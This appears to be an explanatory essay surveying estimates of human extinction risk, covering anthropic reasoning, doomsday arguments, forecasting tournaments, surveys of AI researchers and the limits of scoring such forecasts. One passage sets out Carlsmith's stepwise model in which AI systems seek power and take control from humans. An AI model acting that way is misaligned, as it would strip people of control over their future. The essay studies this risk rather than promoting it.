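If they are right, the geological record leads even careful scientists to underestimate the risk of extinction. But the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that they overlook a second effect. A history without a fatal eruption can make a planet look safer than it is, but it is also evidence that the planet is not very dangerous, because people on dangerous planets are less likely to survive. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

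To see how, suppose there are another 1,000 planets where the chance of an eruption is only 10%. Of these safer planets, 900 have no eruption, and people survive on 10 of the 100 that do. Now suppose a survivor doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on.

- If she finds an eruption in her planet's past, there are 50 dangerous planets and 10 safe ones where she might be. The odds are five to one that hers is dangerous.
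- If she finds none, there are 500 dangerous planets and 900 safe ones, so the odds are five to nine.

She would get the same odds if eruptions never killed anyone. An eruption would still be five times as likely on a dangerous planet as on a safe one (50% against 10%), and no eruption would still be five-ninths as likely (50% against 90%). She can therefore use the record without adjusting for how deadly the eruptions are.

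Thomas argues that people on Earth can count humanity's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can object that people had to find themselves on a planet with survivors, so their survival is no evidence about eruptions. Thomas answers with the example of Jill, a Martian who has watched the Earth's whole history from a safe distance. Jill could have seen humanity die out, so she can certainly count its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. A person on Earth who knows the same history has the same evidence about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason for the two to disagree.

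The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point with two guns, one that fires 999 times out of 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at your head, pull the trigger and survive. Your survival is evidence that you picked the safer gun, so you have a reason to keep it if you must play again. Players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while players who switch have about one chance in 1,000. Jonas Moss, who commented on the essay, at first defended the view that survival gives you no information, but on that view you would have no reason to prefer either gun for the second round.

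Each side makes concessions. Ćirković and colleagues accept that they use toy models, and that evidence from beyond the Earth reduces the bias. Astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies, for example, even if a nearby one would have killed them. Thomas accepts that if you already knew the true risk of an eruption, and knew that none had been fatal, you should expect to find fewer past eruptions than the risk would suggest. This is where the factor of 5.5 comes from. He also accepts that his argument depends on a disputed view of when people should match their beliefs to known chances. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, whose author says they are extremely uncertain, allows that the shadow would exist if there were a great many inhabited planets and you reasoned as if you were a random one of the observers at the same stage of their planet's history as you. But it is unclear what the same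 stage would mean for aliens, or why you should ignore all other observers.

The dispute makes little difference to the bound on natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that humans might need a long time to develop the science to study their own past. If so, anyone able to ask the question would find a long record of survival, however high the risk had been. They tested several models of this delay. If the ability arises by chance in a single step, correcting for the delay raises the limit from one in 87,000 to at most about one in 53,000. The record becomes useless only if humans were very unlikely to develop science in less than about 190,000 years. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks the limit needs no correction,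 because the fact that humans lasted long enough to develop science is itself evidence that the risk was low.

The shadow would matter more if it also hid dangers that people could now trigger. *A Pin and a Balloon* argues that the Earth's climate may have stayed habitable for billions of years through luck alone. If so, it could be much more fragile than its history suggests, and relatively small human changes might tip it into a runaway greenhouse. But if survival is evidence of safety, as Thomas argues, the climate's long history should make people less worried about that risk.

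### Gott's argument from past duration

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, published in *Nature* in 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used the same 200,000 years to predict how long humanity has left. He assumed that there is nothing special about the present moment, which gives a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95% of humanity's existence. At the start of that range, 2.5% of humanity's existence has passed, and the future will be 39 times as long as the past. At the end, 97.5% has passed, and the future will be one thirty-ninth as long as the past. Gott therefore predicted with 95% confidence that humanity will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

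His method gives no special reason to worry about this century. It assigns a probability of 1/(1 + *Y*) to something lasting at least another *Y* times its present age. A century is 0.0005 times humanity's present age, so the chance of surviving another one is 99.95%. The remaining 0.05% risk is almost exactly what Laplace's rule gives.

In *Space Longevity*, Gott tested the formula on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, predicting how much longer each would stay in power. The 95% predictions were right 94.55% of the time, assuming that no leader still in office served past the age of 100. Gott also notes that his range for humanity's total lifespan is in line with the lifespans of other species, since mammal species last about two million years on average. But his range is so wide, from about 205,000 to eight million years, that it would be hard for a typical mammal species to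 fall outside it.

The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that the formula doesn't work once you know how old something is. It gives a 90-year-old woman a 50% chance of living to 180, which is absurd given what we know about human lifespans. Caves shows that the assumption of an ordinary moment justifies the formula only for a thing of unknown age, or for a large group of things observed at random times. Someone who learns the age of a particular thing should rule out every shorter lifespan and judge the remaining ones by whatever else they know.

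Gott's success with the world leaders is what Caves would expect, because they were a large group observed at one moment. It doesn't show the formula is right about any particular leader. Caves gives the example of the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917. In 1996 Gott predicted with 95% confidence that they would next win between 1999 and 5077. Under his formula, they had a 10% chance of winning by 2005, when they did win. The chance would have been 26% if every team were assumed to be equally good.

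Caves thinks the formula is suitable for things with no identifiable timescale, when all we know is their age. In humanity's case we know more than that. We know roughly how long mammal species last and how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and we know that people have recently acquired new ways to kill each other.

### The doomsday argument from birth rank

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed another argument in 1983, and the philosopher John Leslie became its best-known advocate. It uses the number of people who have lived instead of the number of years humanity has survived, and its conclusion is far more alarming.

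About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose there are only two possible futures. In one, humanity dies out fairly soon, after 200 billion people have lived. In the other, it spreads and flourishes until 200 trillion have lived. Before considering your own place in history, you give early extinction a probability of 5%. Suppose also that you are equally likely to be any of the people who will ever live. Your chance of being roughly the 100 billionth is then 1,000 times as high if 200 billion people ever live as it is if 200 trillion do. This multiplies the odds of early extinction by 1,000, from 5 to 95 up to 5,000 to 95. Your probability of early extinction rises from 5% to 98%, without any new evidence about specific threats such as asteroids or weapons.

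The main objection is that your existence is also evidence for a larger population, because more people means more chances for one of them to be you. A future with 1,000 times as many people would make your existence 1,000 times as likely, which exactly cancels the doomsday effect and brings the probability back to 5%. Philosophers call this the self-indication assumption. A drawback is that it also implies you should be almost certain that the universe is full of people, just because you exist.

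The argument also requires you to decide which group you are a random member of, and it is unclear whether that group should include Neanderthals, or intelligent machines that might exist in a million years. *Against Anthropic Shadow* reports that Bostrom himself rejects the argument because it depends so heavily on this choice. Thomas argues that in ordinary situations you should simply believe the known chances. If a fair coin decides whether humanity will have a short or a long future, the chance of a short one is 50%, however many people would live in each.

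*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the argument by claiming that the self-indication assumption fails once we consider the different ways observers might be spread across the universe. It concludes that the risk of global catastrophe now exceeds 0.2% a year, or about 18% a century. *How to Select Observers* (2020) concludes instead that, to a first approximation, being alive now should not change your view of how long the world will last, and that the apparent doomsday effect comes from people's starting assumptions. The disagreement is about how to reason, so better data on asteroids or nuclear arsenals would not resolve it. Researchers are still proposing new rules for reasoning from one's own existence, most recently in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), which applies one to the question of where life is likely to arise.

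The doomsday argument raises the probability of an early end but does not show what would cause it. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* suggests that people who accept some version of the argument should become more concerned about dangers that affect civilisations everywhere, but no more concerned about those that affect only us. For example, they should worry more that supernovae in general are deadlier than astronomers think, but not that one particular nearby star will explode. By the same reasoning, a technology that every advanced civilisation eventually discovers should worry them more than a political crisis that could happen only on Earth.

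## Published estimates for the coming century

Humanity's long survival is poor evidence about the risk from recently invented technologies, so estimates for the next hundred years have to rely mostly on judgement. Scholars have published such estimates since at least the 1990s. Aird (2020) collected many of them in a public spreadsheet and warned that most were estimates of slightly different things.

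John Leslie, the philosopher who championed the doomsday argument, wrote in 1996 that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent". That leaves a risk of at least 30%, or about 7% per century if the risk is constant. In 2002 Bostrom put the chance of an existential disaster at 25% or more, but gave no time period. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than an even chance of lasting until 2100. His figure is not an estimate of extinction, because a civilisation can collapse while hundreds of millions of people live on. The philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at only 1%.

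Other estimates come from groups, including participants in a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, users of the prediction website Metaculus, and the experts and superforecasters in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. The table gives the main estimates of the risk from all causes combined. Those from before 2020 are now mostly of historical interest.

| Estimator | Year | Event | Period | Figure | Method |
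|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 1996 | Extinction | Next five centuries | 30% or more | Individual judgement |
| Bostrom | 2002 | Existential disaster | None given | 25% or more | Individual judgement |
| Rees | 2003 | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | 50% or more | Individual judgement |
| Oxford conference | 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% (median) | Survey |
| Metaculus users | 2019 | No living humans | On 1 January 2100 | 1% (median), 8% (mean) | Prediction platform |
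| MacAskill | 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe | 21st century | 1% | Individual judgement |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | 1 in 6 | Individual judgement |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Population below 5,000 | To 2100 | 6% (median) | Tournament |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Population below 5,000 | To 2100 | 1% (median) | Tournament |

Averaging such figures can mislead. Aird's spreadsheet converts eight estimates into a risk per century, and their mean is 18%. One of the eight is Rees's figure for civilisation, and without it the mean would be 13.5%. Aird notes that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He leaves out the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change that assumed a 0.1% annual risk, because its figure was not really an estimate.

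### One person's judgement

Ord breaks down his one in six estimate by cause. He gives AI that does not share human aims about a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120. Engineered pandemics get one in 30, and a group of other human-made dangers, including nanotechnology, gets one in 50. Nuclear war and climate change get one in 1,000 each, natural pandemics and supervolcanoes one in 10,000 each, and asteroids and comets one in a million. AI therefore accounts for more than half of the total, and natural causes for about a thousandth.

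A list like this can make some dangers look too small, because one problem can make another worse. Ord guesses that if climate change stopped being an issue for the next century, total existential risk would fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. That could be up to ten times the one in 1,000 he gives climate change as a direct cause. He reasons that countries would have fewer reasons to quarrel, and that people who now work on the climate could work on other dangers.

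Ord says his numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. Even by that standard he and MacAskill disagree, since Ord's one in six is about 17 times MacAskill's 1%. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that failure to align AI with human aims reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. He added that he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again. In a 2014 interview, Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, put the chance that humanity would not survive AI at one in three, then changed it to 50% for AI that was truly superintelligent.

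People disagree even more about engineered pathogens than about AI, which gets most of the attention in these disputes. Ord's figure of one in 30, or about 3%, is close to the 2% that the Oxford conference gave for extinction from the single biggest engineered pandemic. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that biological warfare and terrorism carry a 0.00019% annual risk of existential catastrophe, or about 0.02% per century. In a reply to Ord, James Fodor put the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002% over the century. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Armstrong put the risk from synthetic biology at 0.0001%.

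The highest of these estimates is more than 30,000 times the lowest. Different definitions explain little of this gap, because Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the chance of human extinction or a collapse without recovery, which is close to what Ord means by an existential catastrophe. Fodor asked readers not to take his estimates very seriously. He said nobody had enough information for a sensible figure and that he gave one mainly to show how much he disagreed with Ord.

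### Models that multiply conditional steps

Some authors divide a disaster into steps that must all happen. They estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the danger that AI systems will take power from humans. He had in mind highly capable systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to carry them out. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the first four steps and the probabilities that Carlsmith gave them for the period up to 2070:

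- It will become possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
- People will have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
- It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
- Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, perhaps more than a trillion dollars' worth: 65%.

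The chance that all four happen is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135, or about 14%

A trillion dollars of damage is far from the end of humanity. Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, so he must have put the chance that such damage would lead to a permanent loss of human control at a little under 40%. He published the model in 2021 and raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

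Two people can easily use the model to see where they disagree. Someone who now considers the first step certain, but accepts the other estimates, would raise the original 5% to nearly 8%. Someone who adds ten percentage points to each of the four steps would get more than 9%. Small differences that nobody could settle by argument can therefore almost double the result. The result also covers only disasters that follow this path, so someone worried about terrorists using AI to make weapons would have to estimate that risk separately.

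Fodor also examined a single path and put the existential risk from AI at 0.05% over a century, 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed some of Fodor's inputs and offered his own estimates, which were much higher. Hadshar gives Fodor's result as 0.0005%, a hundred times lower than the 0.05% that Aird records. Perhaps someone mistook the fraction 0.0005, which equals 0.05%, for a percentage.

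David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after global disasters, modelled the risk of nuclear war by multiplying the annual probability of a full-scale war by the harm it would do to humanity's long-term future. He estimated the harm from a survey sent to 31 researchers, which received seven replies, including his own. The model implies that the risk of nuclear war reduces humanity's future potential by about 0.29% each year, or about 25% if that continued for a century. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%, but a war that made the future somewhat worse would count towards Denkenberger's figure and not Ord's. The result also depends on the choice of inputs. Anders Sandberg adapted the same model and got 0.051% a year, less than a fifth of Denkenberger's result.

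### The persuasion tournament of 2022

Before the tournament, researchers had few systematic surveys to draw on. Ezra Karger, who helped run it, recalls finding one from a conference where people had written down their forecasts very quickly. He says in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the organisers spent about six months writing definitions, some three pages long, so that everyone would forecast the same events.

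The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but another post by the Forecasting Research Institute gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second version is almost certainly right, because Hadshar's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers cite these figures in the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and add that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Specialists who thought the subject far-fetched may have been less willing to spend months on it.

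The forecasters worked in four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, and the members revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

Forecasters also had to explain their reasoning at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. For questions about dates after 2030, they rewarded the forecasters who best predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, using a version of a scoring method that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed.

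In Hadshar's table, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is 3% for the AI experts, only 29 of whom answered, and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The medians for extinction from any cause were 6% and 1% respectively. In the interview, Karger appears to mistakenly give these as the figures for AI.

The next table compares the tournament's forecasts for each cause with older estimates. The Oxford and tournament figures are for extinction by 2100, and Ord's are for existential catastrophe by 2120.

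| Cause | Oxford conference, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Tournament experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 2% | 3% | – | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 0.01% | – | 0.0018% |
| All causes | 19% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The organisers left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders feared that discussing them might spread dangerous information. The superforecasters' figure comes from a separate, later survey.

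Ord and the superforecasters disagree about the relative sizes of the risks as well as the overall level. Ord considers engineered pandemics about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters considered nuclear war about seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens. Hadshar's claim that they agree on how AI, nuclear war and natural causes compare is only partly true. Both put the risk from nuclear war at least ten times as high as the risk from natural causes, but Ord puts the risk from AI 100 times as high as the risk from nuclear war, and the superforecasters put it only about five times as high.

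The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction from AI, pathogens, nuclear war and natural causes add up to about 0.5%, half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians of separate questions don't have to add up to the median for the total, and some forecasters may also have left room for dangers that no question mentioned.

The experts and superforecasters disagree about AI risk partly because they disagree about whether very powerful AI will exist by 2100. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

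People who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower figures. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median for extinction from AI was 0.24% for the AI experts and 0.088% for the superforecasters. If people who predict opinions well also tend to predict events well, this favours the lower estimates. However, only five experts were in that top fifth. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

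The institute later tried harder to find the source of the disagreement over AI. It brought together 22 people, divided between a worried group, whose typical estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and sceptics, whose typical estimate was 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates moved little closer. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with the worried group giving an 88% chance and the sceptics 90%. They also looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds, but the most useful one would be expected to narrow the gap of 25 percentage points by only about one point.

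The two groups' estimates were much closer for a longer period. For the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about when the danger will come. That may be right, but the very bad outcomes also included cases where half of humanity died and the survivors lived much worse, so the sceptics' figure may have risen from 0.1% to 30% partly because the question covered more kinds of disaster.

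The tournament's participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute has since found that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run several surveys of people who publish in the field. In its 2017 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that machines as capable as humans would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction. Its 2023 survey received answers from 2,778 researchers. One version of the main question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this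 version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is almost 16%. A headline reporting that researchers see a one in six chance of disaster would describe the average answer, but most researchers gave a lower one.

Besides extinction, the question covered outcomes in which people survive, possibly for a very long time, without any control over their future, so the 5% is hard to compare with the 3% from the tournament's AI experts. The question also gave no time period. Another version limited it to the next 100 years, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for that version. The limit made so little difference that the respondents apparently expected most of the danger to come within a century.

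AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He declined after reading the questions because, as he explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them took for granted that AI might be an existential threat. Some required respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans at every task. The 5% question did not, so that part of his objection does not apply to it. But about 86% of those invited did not take part, and if many of them shared his view, the survey would overstate how worried the field was.

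AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Czech news site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, based on 1,489 answers. The median had doubled since 2023 while the mean had hardly changed, which suggests that researchers with middling views had become more worried but the most worried had not. The change could also come from who answered, since only about a tenth of the people invited did. The answers also predate anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

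### Prediction platforms

Metaculus combines probability estimates from anyone who registers, and users can revise theirs later. In July 2019, its users' median estimate of the probability that there would be no living humans on 1 January 2100 was 1%, and their mean was 8%. Hadshar cites a later Metaculus figure of 1.9% for extinction from AI alone by 2100. This is higher than the 2019 median for all causes together, which would be a contradiction if the same people had given both figures on the same day. The figures come from separate questions at different times, and some users may have become more worried in between.

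Forecasting platforms normally encourage honesty by scoring people once the outcome is known. For extinction, this gives users a reason to answer too low, because those who said 0% get the best score if humanity survives, and nobody will be left to lose points if it doesn't. Some people answer honestly anyway, but the scoring does not reward them for it. *Is it so much to ask*, an essay by someone who usually trusts such platforms, finds none of the combined forecasts of existential risk reliable.

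### Warnings from inside AI companies

The newest figures come mostly from individuals who work on AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate for the whole century must be at least as high.

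In the same month, Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the largest AI companies. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he called absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that Irving did not say what period his estimate covers. Klainerman also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if governments pass no regulation and companies do not agree to slow down. Williams's overall estimate could be far lower, depending on how likely he thinks regulation is.

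Palisade acknowledges that these interviews can't show what most people in the industry think, because it found interviewees through its own contacts, a large share of the interviewees work on safety, and the people who agreed to talk were mainly those with something to say.

| Estimator | Year | Event caused by AI | Period | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference | 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 5% (median) | Survey |
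| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | 10% | Individual judgement |
| Carlsmith | 2021–22 | Existential catastrophe | To 2070 | 5%, later over 10% | Conditional steps |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | Population below 5,000 | To 2100 | 3% (median) | Tournament |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Population below 5,000 | To 2100 | 0.38% (median) | Tournament |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None given | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) | Survey |
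| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None reported | 10% (median), 18% (mean) | Survey |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Extinction | Next decade | Over 10% | Individual judgement |
| Nanda | 2026 | Extinction | None reported | 10% or more | Individual judgement |
| Irving | 2026 | Extinction | None given | About 50% | Individual judgement |

The same percentage can describe very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his AI work, considers a 10% chance that AI kills everyone not unreasonable. The article also cites an MIT AI Risk Initiative panel of more than 270 experts, which gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless companies and governments add safeguards. The panel counted over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic, so a severe financial crash could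 qualify without killing anyone.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late spring 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a disaster that killed at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. That threshold is much higher than the MIT panel's, but the question is still about global catastrophe, so the answers do not belong in a table of extinction estimates.

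Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, more than 10% by 2036, contrasts most sharply with the tournament's. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts gave median estimates of 0.02% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050. Hubinger is one person who works on this danger professionally, and he spoke out during a week of public alarm, so his estimate is weak evidence of how far experts in general have changed their minds. The median doubled between the AI Impacts surveys, which is better evidence that experts have become more worried, despite the low response rate.

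## How far the estimates can be trusted

The tournament's forecasters also answered questions about the near future, and the Forecasting Research Institute has compared some of their answers with what happened. By mid-2025, 38 questions about weapons, clean energy, carbon capture and progress in AI had known outcomes. The comparison is a fair test of how well the forecasters understood those subjects, but it is much weaker evidence of how accurate their extinction estimates are.

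### The first 38 outcomes

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three questions were about AI scores on standard tests: MATH, a set of mathematics problems; MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. A fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that forecasters had assigned to the actual outcomes.

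| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance isn't necessarily wrong when it happens, because such events should happen one time in ten. The forecasts look worse when four such events happen, but these four all depended on how fast AI improved in general, so they count as fewer than four separate mistakes.

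The forecasters made the opposite mistake with green technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

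Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

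The success of the no-change rule shows that a good forecasting record doesn't prove an ability to predict rare events. Someone who applied the rule to human extinction would predict survival every year and be right until the year extinction happened. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, so forecasters could do well on them without being good at spotting exceptions.

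The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. These results therefore don't help readers choose between an estimate of 0.1% and one of 10%. But with so few questions and such small differences in accuracy, the institute could easily have missed a modest link.

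The AI results are only weak evidence that the experts' 3% for extinction from AI is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%, because a forecaster can be wrong about when AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right about the risk of extinction. The results favour the experts a little, since the superforecasters' low figure rested partly on their belief that powerful AI was a long way off. But when the organisers asked both groups to assume that such AI would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters'.

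More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Why extinction forecasts can't be scored

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If a forecaster believes that the probability is *p* but states *q*, the score she should expect is:

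*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

The expected score is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so she does best by saying what she believes. If she believes an event has a 10% chance, she should expect a score of 0.09 for saying 10% and 0.10 for saying zero.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the first half of the formula. Only (1 − *p*)*q*² remains, and this is lowest when *q* is zero, whatever she believes. Other scoring rules have the same problem. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, mention logarithmic scoring, which penalizes forecasters very heavily for dismissing a rare event that then occurs. That would help with rare wars or epidemics, but not with extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the penalty.

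Humanity's survival until 2100 would also be weak evidence about which group was right. The tournament's experts gave it a 94% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 99%. If you now consider the two groups equally likely to be right, seeing humanity survive should raise your confidence in the superforecasters only from 50% to about 51% (0.99/(0.99 + 0.94)).

We don't know whether superforecasters are good at judging very small probabilities. They earned their name on questions the organisers had chosen because the answers seemed between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues, who helped create the superforecasting programme, admit that nobody has tested its methods on rare, extreme events. They expect the methods' benefits to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but don't know how quickly. To check whether someone's one-in-1,000 forecasts are accurate, a researcher would need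 thousands of them, and few people have made that many.

### Forecasters who predict one another

Reciprocal scoring, in which each team predicts the other team's median answer, gives forecasters a score within days. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses an invented example to explain when this method rewards careful work. Three people must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match.

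If Bob and Charlie both say zero, Anna can only lose by saying 500 million. The same is true of the other two answers, so the prize rewards agreement equally whether they all do the work or all skip it. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three will do the serious modelling whatever happens, and that everyone who does it will arrive at 500 million, they can only win by doing it too.

This solution assumes that careful people reach the same answer. That seems reasonable for next month's oil price, where they can at least use the same data and methods, but much less reasonable for extinction, about which people who have studied the arguments for months still disagree.

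Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. The participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win prizes only by lottery.

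The people who tried to match the superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as those who tried to match reality, and both groups beat the third. On a second measure, which considered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring. These are good results, but every question had an answer within four weeks, and the superforecasters had proved their skill at questions of that kind, which no panel has done for extinction.

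The researchers admit that the method can go wrong if forecasters do too little work, cheat by coordinating with a friend on the other team, or leave out information that they think the other team lacks. Large teams make such omissions less likely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

A shared bias is harder to remove. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic scores better by imitating its optimism than by correcting it. Karger and colleagues reply that organisers can choose people with strong records, who are less likely to be biased. But in 2022 both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal level as early as it did. A participant who expected this would have had to hide her opinion to score well.

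In their later proposal for existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues call such scores a silver standard and checking forecasts against events the gold standard. They would trust the scores only where the scores reduce random variation or bias, or help predict outcomes that people can check.

### Answers that differ a billionfold

A group's median can hide enormous disagreement. In the tournament, AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030 ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten, according to the blogger titotal in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The superforecasters also differed widely over the period to 2100. Their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest, even leaving out those who answered exactly zero.

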